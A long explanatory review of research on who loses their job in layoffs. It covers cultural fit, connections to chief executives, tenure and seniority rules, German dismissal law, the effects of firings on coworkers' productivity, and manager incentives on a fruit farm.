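They estimated that an employee at the 5th percentile of cultural fit had a 46% chance of involuntary exit within three years, about four times the chance of someone with median fit. On arrival, there was no statistically detectable difference in fit between people the firm later removed, people who later quit and people who stayed. Fit then rose among new hires who stayed. Among those the firm later removed, it remained low for the first third of their time there and then fell. Among those who later quit, it kept pace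 with that of the stayers until about halfway through their time at the firm and then declined.

Newcomers whose fit rose faster over their first six months were less likely to be forced out. Someone whose fit rose by an extra third of a standard deviation per month, which would put them around the fastest tenth of newcomers, had a 30% lower risk of involuntary exit. Early adaptation had no detectable effect on quitting, which suggests that it changed how colleagues saw the newcomer more than how the newcomer felt about the firm.

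The gap starts early, which makes it less likely that low fit is only a reaction to an approaching dismissal. Ability could still explain both low fit and dismissal, because a newcomer who is slow to learn the job may also be slow to pick up how people there write, and the researchers did not observe the quality of anyone's work. The scoring partly addresses this problem by using general categories such as pronouns, swearing and emotional words rather than the technical vocabulary of a particular job. The follow-up covers the same 601 people as the original study, so it can't show that the pattern holds at other firms.

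### Friends of the chief executive

Large companies publish separate accounts for their main divisions, which show how well each manager's division is doing. Hadlock, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Your Friends*, used these accounts to follow division managers at 367 American public companies from 2000 to 2015. They counted a manager as connected to the chief executive if the two had degrees from the same university, belonged to the same outside organisation (such as a charity or social club), or had worked for the same earlier employer at the same time. About 18% of managers had at least one such connection.

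These connections are inferred from CVs, so some of the pairs may barely have known each other. The measure also leaves out close friendships that managers may have formed with the chief executive at their current company. Both errors would tend to make friendship look less important than it is.

Companies rarely admit to firing a division manager. In 5,783 manager-years, Hadlock and colleagues found only 17 departures that news reports described as forced or that followed a demotion, but 613 for which the company gave a vague reason or none. They exclude managers who had a new job within a month, left for reasons such as ill health, or were 63 or older, and treat both kinds of departure as mostly "less-than-voluntary". The managers' later careers support this interpretation. Only 18% of those who left had an executive job at another public company within three years, and the typical salary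 in those jobs was 14% lower. Departures were also more common after poor results, which one wouldn't expect if most of these managers had chosen to leave.

In an average year, 6.4% of connected managers left in this way, compared with 12.9% of unconnected ones. Adjusting for the division's results, the company's share returns, size, industry, age and tenure narrowed the gap to 4.2 percentage points, or about 40% of the average departure rate. A fall from the top tenth to the bottom tenth of divisional performance raised the chance of departure by only 1.5 points.

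The protection was greatest where managers most needed it, as the departure rates by performance show:

| Division's results in the previous year | Connected to the chief executive | Not connected |
|---|---|---|
| Worst fifth | 4.9% | 15.6% |
| Second-worst fifth | 5.9% | 13.8% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| Second-best fifth | 6.1% | 12.5% |
| Best fifth | 7.1% | 10.5% |

Unconnected managers were more likely to leave when their results were worse. Connected managers showed no such pattern, and if anything those with the worst results left least often. Only about 60 connected managers left, so the variation within their column means little, but the difference between the two groups in how much results mattered is statistically significant. For connected managers, this is close to the strong version of the claim, in which output hardly matters. Many of the connected managers who left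 may even have done so by choice, since their departures had so little to do with performance.

### Whether connected managers were better at the job

Hadlock and colleagues tested in several ways whether connected managers had low turnover because they were better than their results suggested and the chief executive knew it. In divisions whose results were in the worst tenth of the sample, only 1 of 35 connected managers lost their job in the following year, compared with 17 of 135 unconnected ones. The connected managers' divisions then recovered less on average, the opposite of what we would expect if the chief executives had been right to be patient. Their return on assets improved by an average of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 14.9 points in the other divisions. The medians differed by only about two points, so a few large recoveries probably account for much of the difference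 in averages.

Other employers did not seem to rate connected managers more highly either. A connection made no difference to a manager's chance of moving straight to a new company, though it should have raised that chance if connections were a sign of general ability. Of the roughly 60 connected managers who left without a job to go to, about 5 (8%) found an executive post at another public company within three years, compared with 19% of unconnected managers. Hadlock and colleagues take this as a sign that chief executives let go of only the weakest managers among their friends. But if connected managers were more likely to leave by choice, some of them may not have been looking for another job.

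Investors also reacted poorly to promotions of connected managers. Across 52 such promotions, the company's shares fell on the announcement by an average of 1.3% relative to what the market's movements would predict, while promotions of unconnected managers had almost no effect.

The researchers found signs of favouritism but don't conclude that it explains all of the protection. The protection was larger at companies with weaker oversight of the chief executive (6.6 points, against 1.6 at the others), as you would expect from favouritism. But it was also larger in divisions outside the company's main line of business (6.4 points against 1.9). A chief executive probably understands those divisions less well, so a manager they trust to be frank could be worth keeping there.

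The gap doesn't seem to arise because companies with a gentle culture both hire people from the boss's circle and avoid firing anyone. It was nearly as large when Hadlock and colleagues limited the connected group to managers who were the only connected one at their company. They also found 43 cases in which a connected and an unconnected manager ran the same division together, so both had the same results. Three of the connected managers left, compared with eight of the unconnected ones. The difference is in the same direction as the main result, but with so few departures it could be chance.

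Connected managers who were already running their division when the chief executive took over had about the same protection as those who took charge later, so the protection doesn't come only from chief executives' reluctance to fire people they chose themselves. The kind of connection may matter more. Shared employers and shared organisations each cut the chance of departure by slightly over 5 percentage points, while a shared university cut it by about 2.4, though the gap between these effects could be due to chance.

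It is uncertain how far this applies to ordinary employees. A chief executive knows the division managers personally and has a direct say in whether they stay. An ordinary employee's friend can help only if that friend can reach whoever drafts the layoff list, which fits what Wu's managers said about names that come up in meetings.

If the protection comes from the chief executive, it should end when the chief executive leaves. Hadlock and colleagues looked at division managers whose chief executive had left at 63 or older, apparently to retire. In the following year, 3 of the 4 connected managers left, compared with 5 of the 53 unconnected ones. Four managers are too few to prove much, and some may have chosen to leave because the chief executive had, but we would expect this difference if their jobs had depended on the connection.

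## How much do tenure, job title, location and law decide?

A worker's tenure counts the same under a new boss, but a worker can lose a senior friend's protection when that friend leaves. Job title, location and legal status can also protect workers whom the people deciding the layoffs don't know. In many layoffs, one of these four factors determines much of the list before anyone compares performance.

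Kalev surveyed 833 American workplaces in 2002 for *How You Downsize Is Who You Downsize* (2014), mostly through their human resources managers. Of these, 327 had cut more than a tenth of their staff at some point since 1980. Asked how they chose whom to lay off, 43% named position, 30% tenure and 37% performance evaluations, and they could name more than one. Another 26% had left the choice to each department or used some other criterion.

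So about 63% of these employers did not make evaluations a formal criterion. Performance may still have counted at some of them, since departments that were free to choose could have picked their weakest performers, and an employer may abolish a position partly because of who holds it.

### Cutting by job title

In a position-based layoff, the firm decides which jobs it needs and lays off the people in the others. Kalev could not follow individuals, so she used the reports that larger employers send the US government each year on the race and sex of their staff. She compared the race and sex makeup of each workplace's managers before a downsizing with their makeup in the two years after it.

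Compared with downsizings that followed no formal rule, layoffs based on position raised the odds that a manager was a white man by about 16%. They lowered the odds for white women by 16% and for Black managers by 12%. Layoffs based on tenure lowered the odds for white women by 12% and made no clear difference for Black managers. Layoffs based on evaluations hardly changed the make-up of management.

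In a workplace with an average mix, position-based cuts raised white men's share of managers from 70.7% to 77% and lowered Black managers' share from 4.4% to 3.7%. Kalev says white women's share fell by 20%, but her figures (20% of managers before, 15% after) imply a 25% fall.

Her explanation is that women and Black managers more often held the jobs that firms cut first, in support functions such as human resources or community outreach, and had joined management more recently. One manager, explaining why his firm had lost so many women, said, "it wasn't the group that we kept".

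This partly contradicts Elvira and Zatzick's expectation that clearer layoff rules would have narrowed the racial gap at the financial firm. In Kalev's data, a formal rule based on position or tenure made things worse than having no rule. When in-house lawyers reviewed the layoff, position-based cuts no longer lowered the share of Black managers, though they still lowered the share of white women. Review by outside lawyers made no detectable difference.

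Comparing each workplace with itself over time controls for lasting differences between firms, such as a sexist culture. But the make-up of management two years later also depends on who quit and whom the firm hired or promoted. The sample includes only workplaces that survived until 2002, and some managers were recalling decisions made long before.

Kalev also had no data on how good anyone was at their job, so her study doesn't test her claim in Fortune's *The right – and wrong – way to do layoffs* (2014) that with performance-based cuts "only the best performers are kept". That claim is too optimistic, because performance ratings are noisy.

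### Where a person works

Location matters most when an employer closes a whole site. Seniority doesn't help then, because it ranks people against colleagues who are also leaving.

Even when a site stays open, distance from headquarters could raise a person's risk of losing their job, because fewer people in the meetings that Wu's managers described would probably recognise the name of someone at a distant office. This is an inference from her interviews, not something she measured. A local manager's reluctance to cut people they see every day could lower that risk.

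The Gallup figures on remote workers concern the recent layoffs that employers attribute to AI and belong with the evidence on those layoffs. Earlier evidence is about a related question, who leaves when an employer orders people back to the office. In *Return to Office and the Tenure Distribution*, Van Dijcke, Gunsilius and Wright (2024) used résumés to compare the spread of tenure and seniority at Microsoft, SpaceX and Apple, each against a blend of other firms. They estimated that both tenure and seniority fell after the return to the office.

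In a study of three famous companies, office mandates seemed to drive senior employees away. The study covered all departures, not only layoffs. If the same is true elsewhere, an employer that cuts staff through an office mandate will lose some of the people whom a seniority rule would have kept.

### Last in, first out

Under a last-in-first-out rule, the employer lays off the newest people first. The best-known evidence on how far American employers follow such rules comes from an old survey, reported in *Length of Service, Terminations and the Nature of the Employment Relationship* (Abraham and Medoff, 1983). The survey went to the personnel heads of 1,025 randomly chosen firms outside farming and construction, and 42% replied.

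They asked respondents who had seen a workforce reduction whether the firm would lay off a senior employee in place of a junior one. They did not ask whether senior workers lost their jobs less often, since that could mean senior workers were better. The possible answers were never, only if the junior employee was worth *significantly* more "on net" to the company, or whenever the junior employee was worth more. "On net" presumably means after allowing for pay.

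| Employees | Never | Only if the junior is worth significantly more | Whenever the junior is worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, in a union | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Hourly, no union | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Salaried, no union | 24% | 57% | 19% |

The last column is Hall's rule, which few employers said they followed. The middle column matches the mixed version of the claim. "Never" matches the strong version, at least when the choice is between a senior and a junior worker.

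Much of this protection was custom rather than written policy. Written policies made seniority the most important factor in permanent layoffs for 78% of the union groups, but for only 16% of the non-union hourly groups and 3% of the salaried groups.

One person answered for each firm and may have described the firm's ideals more than its behaviour. The published version, *Length of Service and Layoffs in Union and Nonunion Work Groups* (Abraham and Medoff, 1984), drew on about 200 firms. Far fewer American workers belong to unions now, so the strongest protection in the table covers a much smaller group. Kalev's later figure of 30% for tenure rules is not directly comparable, because an employer could favour long-serving staff without having a rule about it.

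Newer research uses government records that link workers to their employers, and so to their colleagues. Researchers can therefore separate tenure, the number of years someone has been at a firm, from seniority, their tenure relative to their colleagues'. Someone with five years' tenure is senior at a firm that has just doubled in size, but junior at one that has hired almost no one since they joined.

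*Returns to tenure or seniority?* (Buhai, Portela and colleagues, 2014) found in Danish and Portuguese records that the most recently hired workers were the first to leave. Among workers with the same tenure, those with more seniority relative to their coworkers were less likely to leave. Senior workers also earned more, so low pay doesn't explain why they kept their jobs. But higher pay gives people a reason to stay, and the departures include quits as well as layoffs, so some of the pattern may reflect workers' choices.

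*Seniority rules, worker mobility and wages* gives more direct evidence of the rules' effect by comparing units of the same companies in Sweden, which has last-in-first-out rules, and Finland, which has different ones. Senior workers were relatively less likely to leave in Sweden, but only in shrinking firms and among low-wage workers. One would expect such a rule to matter in those cases, which makes it more likely that the rule is the cause. Pay also rose more steeply with seniority in Sweden.

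### Whether tenure stands in for skill

Someone who has spent ten years at a firm usually knows things that a newcomer doesn't, such as which customers pay late or how to get a decision out of another department. Economists call this firm-specific human capital, meaning skill that is worth more at one employer than anywhere else. If tenure measures it, an employer who selects by tenure is partly selecting by value, and Hall's rule explains some of the protection described above.

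Buhai and colleagues gave a similar explanation in an earlier version of their paper. Hiring someone costs the firm money that it can't get back if the person leaves. In their model, this is enough to produce last in, first out, even if nobody values long service for its own sake. A worker and firm in the model part only when neither would gain from continuing.

*The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (2023) points out that tenure may also reflect firm-specific skill, pay that the employer has deferred until later in a career, or a well-paid job that took the worker years to find. A link between tenure and job loss can't show which of these is responsible.

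Abraham and Medoff designed their question to deal with this problem by asking about junior workers who are worth more to the firm even after counting what the senior ones know. In a companion paper, *Length of Service and the Operation of Internal Labor Markets* (1983), they argue that the evidence on layoffs and pay does not fit the view that experience protects people by making them more productive. But the answers to their question are reliable only if managers judge value well. A manager who overlooks the questions the slower clerk answers would underrate that clerk, and would describe a sensible decision to keep the clerk as favouritism towards long service.

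The comparison of Sweden and Finland doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of value. A worker should learn about as much in ten years at a company's Swedish unit as at its Finnish one, so firm-specific skill alone can't easily explain why seniority protects people more in Sweden, though other differences between the countries might. Buhai and colleagues' finding about equal tenure is less decisive than it looks. Two people with ten years' service should have similar skills, but an employer cutting jobs compares each with their own colleagues, and the one surrounded by newcomers will look better.

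Some of the protection that comes with tenure is therefore probably a reward for skill, and some comes from the rules and customs themselves. None of these studies measures how much comes from each.

### Germany, where output is the exception

Germany's Protection Against Dismissal Act, the *Kündigungsschutzgesetz* (1951), covers people who have been with their employer for more than six months. Since 2004 it has generally applied only to workplaces with more than ten employees, as *Agenda 2010 reform of German labour law* explains. An employer can dismiss a worker because of their personal circumstances, their conduct, or urgent operational needs. Layoffs count as operational dismissals, and for these the Act also regulates whom the employer may pick.

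In Germany, an employer choosing which employees to dismiss has to consider length of service, age, dependants and severe disability, but not output. *Dismissal procedure in Germany*, a guide by the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives the example of two secretaries, whom the employer may not choose between on competence or attitude.

In practice, as Kind (2013), in *A Level Playing Field*, describes, the employer first groups staff whose jobs are comparable and gives each person points. Those with the fewest points go first. The Act doesn't fix the points, and employers usually bargain over them with a union or the works council, a body that the staff elect. One scheme that came before the Federal Labour Court works like this:

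- one point for each year of age, up to 55
- one point for each year of service up to ten, and two for each year after that
- three points for each child and four for being married
- five points for a disability rated at 50%, and one more for each further 10%

Suppose the quick clerk from the insurance office is 30, single and childless, with one year's service, and so scores 31 points. The slower clerk is 40 and married with one child and ten years' service, and scores 57. The quick clerk loses the job, and would still lose it after settling 200 claims a week instead of 100.

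As an exception, an employer may leave someone out of the comparison if it has a legitimate interest in keeping them, particularly because of their knowledge, skills or performance, or to maintain a balanced workforce. A firm could try to keep the quick clerk this way, but the Act doesn't specify how much better a person has to be.

The criteria are meant to protect the people who would suffer most from losing their job, but the points only roughly match that aim. Kind followed 2,533 Germans who became unemployed and found that age made no difference to their chances of finding work until about 40, yet the scheme above gives a 39-year-old nine more points than a 30-year-old. Bird & Bird's *Rentennähe bei Sozialauswahl berücksichtigungsfähig* reports a Federal Labour Court ruling that lets employers count an older worker's closeness to a pension against them.

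American law forbids discrimination by race, sex or age, but Kalev notes that no law requires employers to use formal layoff rules. A non-union American firm could lay off either clerk for almost any other reason. Long service helps there if a contract, policy or custom makes it count, whereas German employers must consider it unless they can justify an exception.

German law still leaves employers a good deal of control over who loses their job. The scoring compares people only with others in similar jobs, so it doesn't stop a firm from abolishing a whole job category. It also constrains employers less when they agree on a list of names with the works council, because the courts then step in only if the selection is grossly wrong. A worker's standing with colleagues on the works council might matter in that case, though this is a guess.

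Members of the works council have even stronger protection. An employer can't normally dismiss them in a layoff unless the whole site closes.

The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Pläne zur Schwächung des Kündigungsschutzes* (2026) analyses federal employment data. The foundation has close ties to trade unions and opposes loosening the Act. Its researchers, Ernesto Klengel and Toralf Pusch, found that high earners tend to be slightly older than other workers and more often have dependants, both of which should earn them extra points. Yet employers laid them off at a higher rate than any group except low earners. The most likely reason is that the choice of which jobs to cut matters more than the ranking of workers within them, though some high earners may also have been laid off in place of colleagues whom the employer exempted.

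The German government wants to weaken dismissal protection for top earners. *Kündigungsschutzreform* (2026) reports that the cabinet adopted a bill on 18 November that would let employers ask a court, without giving a special reason, to end a top earner's contract in return for severance pay. The bill would take effect in 2028 at the earliest. The coalition's original proposal in July set the threshold at about €177,000 a year, far more than most office workers earn.

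Another part of the package could affect more people. Wenckebach (2026), who opposes the changes, writes in *Reformpaket* that they would also allow longer fixed-term contracts. When such a contract runs out, the job ends without a dismissal, so the employer does not have to compare that worker's points with anyone else's.

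## Why would an employer keep someone whose measured output is low?

German law may require a firm to keep its weaker clerk, but law does not explain why American firms that could lay off almost anyone told Abraham and Medoff that they would often keep a senior worker over a somewhat better junior one.

Explanations differ in who gains when the worker stays. The firm may gain if the worker helps colleagues, knows things about the firm that others don't, or would be expensive to replace, or if firing people would break a promise or upset those who remain. In other explanations, a manager or the worker gains at the firm's expense. A manager may dislike firing people or want to protect a friend, and workers may win a manager over or have the power to make dismissal costly. An owner who knew all the facts would keep the worker who helps colleagues but dismiss the manager's friend.

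### Help and knowledge that no record shows

If employers keep some low-output workers because they help their colleagues, those colleagues should do worse after the helper leaves, but there is little evidence that they do. Kraft found no clear sign of it among long-serving teachers, and Wu left open whether the sociable consultants she studied made their colleagues more productive.

*Exit Ripple Effects* (Gamba, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examined how a departure affects the people left behind, using instant messages sent in 2021 among about 120,000 employees of a large holding company. The researchers counted the roughly 40,000 people who stopped sending messages as having left. Compared with a matched group, the former contacts of someone who left wrote to one another less and were less connected afterwards. We would expect this if the person had helped to hold the group together. But the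 researchers didn't measure output and couldn't separate quits from layoffs. New regulations were also threatening much of the company's business that year, so some of these groups may have been falling apart anyway.

In the Danish survey, employers often cited knowledge of the firm as a reason to keep a worker. But that knowledge should usually raise a worker's measured output. It explains why a firm keeps someone whose output is low only if colleagues rely on it or the firm rarely needs it, as when an unusual claim comes in and only one clerk remembers how the office handled the last one.

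### Replacement costs and promises

Searching for, hiring and training a new worker all cost money. Lindbeck and Snower (2000), in *Insiders versus Outsiders*, call these "production-related" turnover costs, because the firm has to pay them before an outsider can be productive. This makes hiring a kind of investment, an idea they credit to a 1962 paper by Oi. These costs encourage firms to keep staff they don't currently need during a short recession, but may do little to prevent layoffs in a long one.

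Replacement cost gives a persistently weak worker limited protection, since the firm pays it once but loses money every year the worker stays. In some jobs, a weak worker also takes up resources that a better one could use. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, interviewed sales managers, who thought of a poor salesperson in terms of what a productive recruit could do with the same territory and sales leads. Staff turnover in his data was 47% a year, so these firms were used to replacing people.

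A firm may also keep weak workers because it has implicitly promised everyone some job security, and breaking that promise could make the others work less hard. Lindbeck and Snower (2002), in *The Insider-Outsider Theory*, describe one way this could happen. If a firm promotes people for past effort, a higher chance of being fired makes today's effort less likely to lead to a promotion, so workers may put in less.

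Job security can also make people work less. In *Firing Threats*, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Rassenti set up a virtual workplace in which some bosses could fire up to a third of their workers. When the researchers removed that power, production dropped and workers spent much more time on leisure. However, organisations with firing threats did worse than those that used individual incentives, so an employer who can measure output well enough to pay for it may lose little by promising security.

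### What firing people does to those who remain

The most detailed evidence of damage to the remaining workers comes from the manual knitting section of a large sweater factory in Bangladesh. Akerlof, Ashraf and colleagues had observers on the factory floor from January 2014 for *Layoffs and Productivity at a Bangladeshi Sweater Factory* (2023). In February, a protest against moving the section to a new site shut it down for 17 days. In April, a protest about low piece rates turned violent, and workers injured the manager in charge of the floor. The section closed for over a month, during which management fired 101 of its 406 workers for their alleged part in the violence.

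In the months after the section reopened, its daily output was 24% lower than in the same months of the previous year. About two-thirds of the drop came from lower output among the 305 workers who kept their jobs. The rest came from a temporary shortage of workers and from new recruits who were slow at first. But the move, the closure and the quarrel over pay could all have lowered output even if management had fired nobody.

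To isolate the effect of the firings, Akerlof and colleagues compared the surviving workers with one another. Each knitted his sweaters alone, at his own machine, for a piece rate. An engineer estimated how many minutes each style should take, which gave a measure of every worker's monthly output that didn't depend on the style. The researchers also had a map of the floor showing where everyone had worked. The machines stood in 15 blocks, each with about 27 workers and its own supervisor. For each surviving worker i, they calculated an exposure score:

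E(i) = sum over fired workers j in i's block of 1 / D(i,j)

Here D(i,j) is the distance between the two machines, counted roughly in workers. Someone who lost one colleague at the next machine and another two places away scores 1 + 0.5, or 1.5. The score is a proxy for friendship. In a later survey, workers had a 50% chance of socialising outside the factory with a given colleague at the next machine in their own block, and a 37% chance with one two places away.

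The researchers then used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing how output changed after the firings for workers with high and low scores. They adjusted for each worker's usual output and for anything that affected the whole section in a given month. After the firings, a worker whose score was one standard deviation higher, or about 1.5 more fired colleagues at neighbouring machines, produced about 1,350 fewer minutes' worth of sweaters a month. That is about two and a half days' work, or a tenth of average output. Before the firings, the two groups' output had followed the same trend.

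Several details suggest that friendship mattered. Workers rarely talked across the boundary between blocks, and firing someone at the next machine had almost no effect if he belonged to another block. Firing a colleague in front or to the side had a larger effect than firing one behind, with whom it was hard to chat, though that difference could be chance. The researchers estimate that each fired friend reduced a remaining worker's output by two to three days' production a month.

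The drop in output doesn't seem to come from losing the fired workers' help. Another 26 workers quit in the months after the unrest, with no detectable effect on their neighbours' output. Output also didn't clearly fall when neighbours were absent. Both estimates are imprecise, but the workers knitted alone and had little need for each other's help. The factory study is therefore evidence that firing people can lower their coworkers' output, not that the people fired had been making a hidden contribution.

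The surviving workers may have been punishing the factory. Inspectors recorded two kinds of flaw in the sweaters: "defects", which workers had to repair themselves without extra pay, and "mending" flaws, which the factory paid other staff to fix. Mending flaws rose among the workers who had lost more friends, while defects did not consistently increase. Management then seems to have tried to win these workers back by giving them styles that paid better for the time required. Output had almost recovered about seven months after the firings.

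Friends of the fired men may also have already resented the factory because of the dispute. In a later presentation of the study, *Unrest, Layoffs, and Productivity at a Bangladeshi Sweater Factory*, Akerlof, Ashraf and colleagues (2026) adjust for how much each worker's own output fell during the unrest, how well his earlier assignments paid, and how long he had worked there. These adjustments cut the estimate from about 1,500 minutes a month to about 940, which is still clearly different from zero.

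Each extra firing in a block was associated with a fall in output of about 460 minutes a month for each surviving worker there. With about 20 survivors per block and seven months of data, this comes to roughly five months of an average worker's output for each person fired. The factory lost less than that because it paid by the piece, so it did not pay wages for the lost output.

Before the unrest, the fired workers had been as productive as the others, so the study can't show what happens when an employer fires someone whose output is low. An experiment by Heinz, Jeworrek and colleagues (2017), *Measuring Indirect Effects of Unfair Employer Behavior on Worker Productivity*, has the same limitation but the advantage that the researchers chose at random whom to dismiss. They hired 195 people for two shifts in a German call centre, a week apart, and told them there would be no further work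 after that. In some groups, they dismissed 20% of the workers after the first shift and told the rest that this was to save money. In others, they made the same cut but mentioned only that there would be fewer staff.

Workers who knew about the layoffs were 12% less productive in the second shift than workers in the comparison groups, seemingly because they thought the layoffs were unfair. A smaller staff made no difference on its own. Fear of losing their own jobs can't explain the gap, since the second shift was their last and they received their pay for it in advance. Friendship can't explain much of it either, because the researchers had turned away applicants recommended by existing recruits.

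Heinz and colleagues also asked 43 human resources managers to predict the result, and on average their predictions were very accurate. Employers may therefore take this effect into account when they decide whether to fire someone. But the layoffs in the study were random, which is about as unfair as layoffs can be. Colleagues may accept, or even welcome, the dismissal of someone who everyone knows does little work. Heinz and colleagues cite a consistent finding from an experiment on pay by Breza and co-authors. Unequal pay lowered output considerably when workers couldn't easily see who produced more, but had almost no effect when they could see a good reason for it. If dismissals work the same way, firing a weak performer lowers colleagues' output most where individual output is hard to observe.

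### Reasons that serve someone else

Most managers dislike firing people. Econlib's *Firing Aversion* (2012) argues that surveys may exaggerate how much managers care about profit, because managers are supposed to put the company first and may be reluctant to admit to sparing someone out of pity. The post doesn't measure how often this happens. Dislike of firing could be one reason some Chicago principals dropped no probationary teachers.

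Benson measured a different private motive, using records from 244 firms on 7,492 sales managers and 61,092 of their staff. A sales manager typically earns a bonus or a higher commission when the team's combined sales reach a quota. A manager who is just short of the quota late in the year needs every sale, including those made by a poor salesperson the firm would be better off replacing.

Whether one person's sales matter to the manager's quota depends on how much the rest of the team has sold. Benson compared poor performers whose sales could decide whether the manager met the quota with those whose managers would meet or miss it regardless of their sales. He estimates that managers' interest in their own quotas explains 13% to 15% of the cases where managers kept a poor performer or lowered a poor performer's quota. Nearly four times as many quotas were narrowly met as narrowly missed,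 which also suggests that people adjust their behaviour to meet them.

At least 85% of these decisions therefore have other explanations, and some may have been good for the firm. Benson argues that firms let sales managers decide whom to keep because managers know things the sales figures don't show, such as whether a bad year was due to the salesperson or to a poor territory. Keeping a good salesperson after an unlucky year helps the firm, even though it looks lenient in the records.

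Favouritism is harder to defend on these grounds. In Hadlock and colleagues' study, the connected division managers whom chief executives kept did not go on to do better than the rest. Workers can also try to become favourites. In the *Firing Threats* experiment, people tended to try to impress a boss who could fire them. A manager whom a worker has tried to impress may honestly overestimate what that worker contributes, and so keep them in the belief that it benefits the firm.

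Workers can also make dismissal expensive. In Lindbeck and Snower's insider-outsider theory, turnover costs protect existing employees ("insiders") but not others, such as the unemployed ("outsiders"). Besides hiring and training costs, turnover costs include "rent-related" costs, which come from insiders' efforts to protect their position. Insiders may press for severance pay, long notice periods and seniority rules, or take the employer to court. They may also harass outsiders who offer to do the job for less, or refuse to help them. Lindbeck and Snower (1988) developed this argument in *Cooperation, Harassment, and Involuntary Unemployment* to explain why unemployed people don't undercut those who have jobs.

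These costs let insiders ask for higher pay. Suppose an equally productive outsider would do a job for 90, and replacing the insider would cost the equivalent of 5 a year. The insider can then demand up to 95 before the firm gains by replacing them. But an insider who is paid the full 95 no longer has this protection, so even a small fall in output could lead the firm to replace them.

Lindbeck and Snower argue that the theory also applies in the United States, where unions and job protection laws are weak. The sweater factory gives this some support, since its workers had no union but still made the firings costly. The theory predicts that long-serving workers are safer, because turnover costs usually rise with tenure, but it doesn't explain why a weak worker would be safer than a strong one with the same tenure.

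### The retention condition

All of these explanations fit into one sum. A manager keeps a worker if

v + s + f + m ≥ w

where everything is in money per year:

- v is the worker's measured output, meaning the amount the manager expects from now on
- s is the worker's unmeasured contribution, such as help to colleagues
- f is the yearly equivalent of what dismissal would cost the firm, including severance, a replacement, legal trouble and damage to the remaining workers
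- m is the manager's personal cost of firing the worker, such as discomfort, the loss of a friend or a missed bonus
- w is the worker's wage

An owner who cares only about profit leaves out m. Without f and m, the condition is Hall's rule, with v + s as the worker's marginal product.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the slower clerk at the insurance office earns 100 a year. The clerk's claims are worth 80 a year to the firm, and the clerk's answers to other departments are worth 10. Dismissing the clerk would cost the firm 20 once, or 5 a year if the clerk would otherwise have stayed four more years, ignoring interest. The manager would give up 10 a year to avoid the unpleasantness of the firing. For the owner, keeping the clerk is worth 80 + 10 + 5 = 95 a year, less than the salary, so the owner would dismiss the clerk. The manager adds another 10, gets 105, and keeps the clerk.

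With the other numbers unchanged, the owner would keep anyone whose measured output was at least 85, and the manager would keep anyone at 75 or above. People between 75 and 85 keep their jobs only because the manager, rather than the owner, decides. Below 75, even a reluctant manager lets them go. This is the mixed version of the claim that ties and position protect a job.

The size of f depends on how long the worker would otherwise stay. If the slower clerk were going to retire in two years, the same one-off cost of 20 would come to 10 a year. The total without m would then be exactly 100, and the owner would keep the clerk too. Insiders' bargaining power also belongs in f, even though it serves the workers, because the owner can't avoid paying for it.

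The condition compares keeping the worker with leaving the job empty, but a firm may be able to hire someone better. If a recruit would be worth 10 a year more than their pay, after hiring costs, the worker has to be worth 110 to be kept, and the manager would dismiss the clerk as well. The condition also assumes that managers care about the firm's money as much as their own. Keeping the clerk costs the firm 5 a year, so a manager who personally bore only a tenth of that loss would keep the clerk to avoid any discomfort worth more than 0.5.

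### Which reasons have better evidence

There is better evidence that dismissals lower the remaining workers' output than that low-output workers contribute in ways employers don't measure. In the call centre, the remaining workers' output fell even though the dismissals were random. In the sweater factory, workers who lost friends produced less for months. Neither study found that the remaining workers missed the help of those who had gone. Gamba and colleagues found that a leaver's contacts exchanged fewer messages, which could mean that the leaver had been making a hidden contribution, but nobody has shown that output fell as a result.

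The evidence on managers' private reasons is more direct in one respect, because Benson, and Hadlock and colleagues, observed what happened to people with poor results. But they studied sales teams with quotas and executives who knew the chief executive, and most employees are in neither position. Reluctance to fire people is probably much more common than either situation, but none of these studies measured it.

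For ordinary employees, the firm's own reasons, mainly the cost of dismissal and doubts about the accuracy of the records, probably explain more than a manager's quota or friendship does. The firm's reasons apply to almost every job, whereas the manager's affect only some decisions. This ranking is a judgement, because no study here measured s, f and m for the same workers. Among senior managers, Hadlock and colleagues' findings make favouritism look more important. These managers' results are public, and replacing them costs little compared with what a division can lose.

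## Under what conditions do managers protect connected workers?

A manager's reluctance to dismiss someone, the m in the retention condition, protects a weak worker only if the manager loses little by keeping them. An employer can weaken this protection by paying managers for results or by appointing a manager with no ties to the staff. After either change, workers can lose their jobs even if they produce as much as before. The most direct evidence on managers' pay comes from a fruit farm.

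### A bonus for managers

Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2006), in *Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace*, ran an experiment at a leading British producer of soft fruit in the summer of 2003. The pickers and their ten field managers were students from eight Eastern European countries who lived on the farm. Pickers earned a piece rate per kilogram, and each worked alone on a separate row. Each manager looked after about 20 pickers, sending them to new rows as they finished and replacing full crates with empty ones. Managers had a lot of influence over pickers' earnings because some rows had much more fruit than others, and a picker who waited five minutes in every hour for a crate would pick about 8% less.

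In the first half of the season, managers earned a fixed wage. From 27 June, the researchers added a daily bonus that rose with the average kilograms picked per hour on the manager's field, provided the average passed a threshold and the quality of the fruit did not fall. The bonus raised managers' hourly earnings by 7% on average, and by 25% when they earned it. Pickers stayed on piece rates throughout. The managers knew that the owner kept productivity records, but not that they were part of an experiment.

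The researchers counted a picker and a manager as connected if they had the same nationality, lived within five caravans of each other or had arrived at about the same time. Some of these pairs probably weren't friends, but a picker couldn't become connected by working well.

Bandiera and colleagues compared each picker's speed on days with connected managers with the same person's speed on other days, because connected and unconnected pickers might differ in ability. Fields ripened at different times, so each day a general manager sent pickers and managers wherever the farm needed them, and neither had a say. The same picker could therefore work under a connected manager one day and an unconnected one the next. A picker's strength and motivation change little from day to day, so they can't explain a difference in speed. The researchers also adjusted for the field, the managers present, the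 picker's experience and how much of the field's season had passed.

While managers earned fixed wages, a picker was 9.5% faster when connected to every manager on the field than when connected to none. The records list the managers on each field but not which one supervised each picker. After managers began earning a bonus, connections made no difference to pickers' speed.

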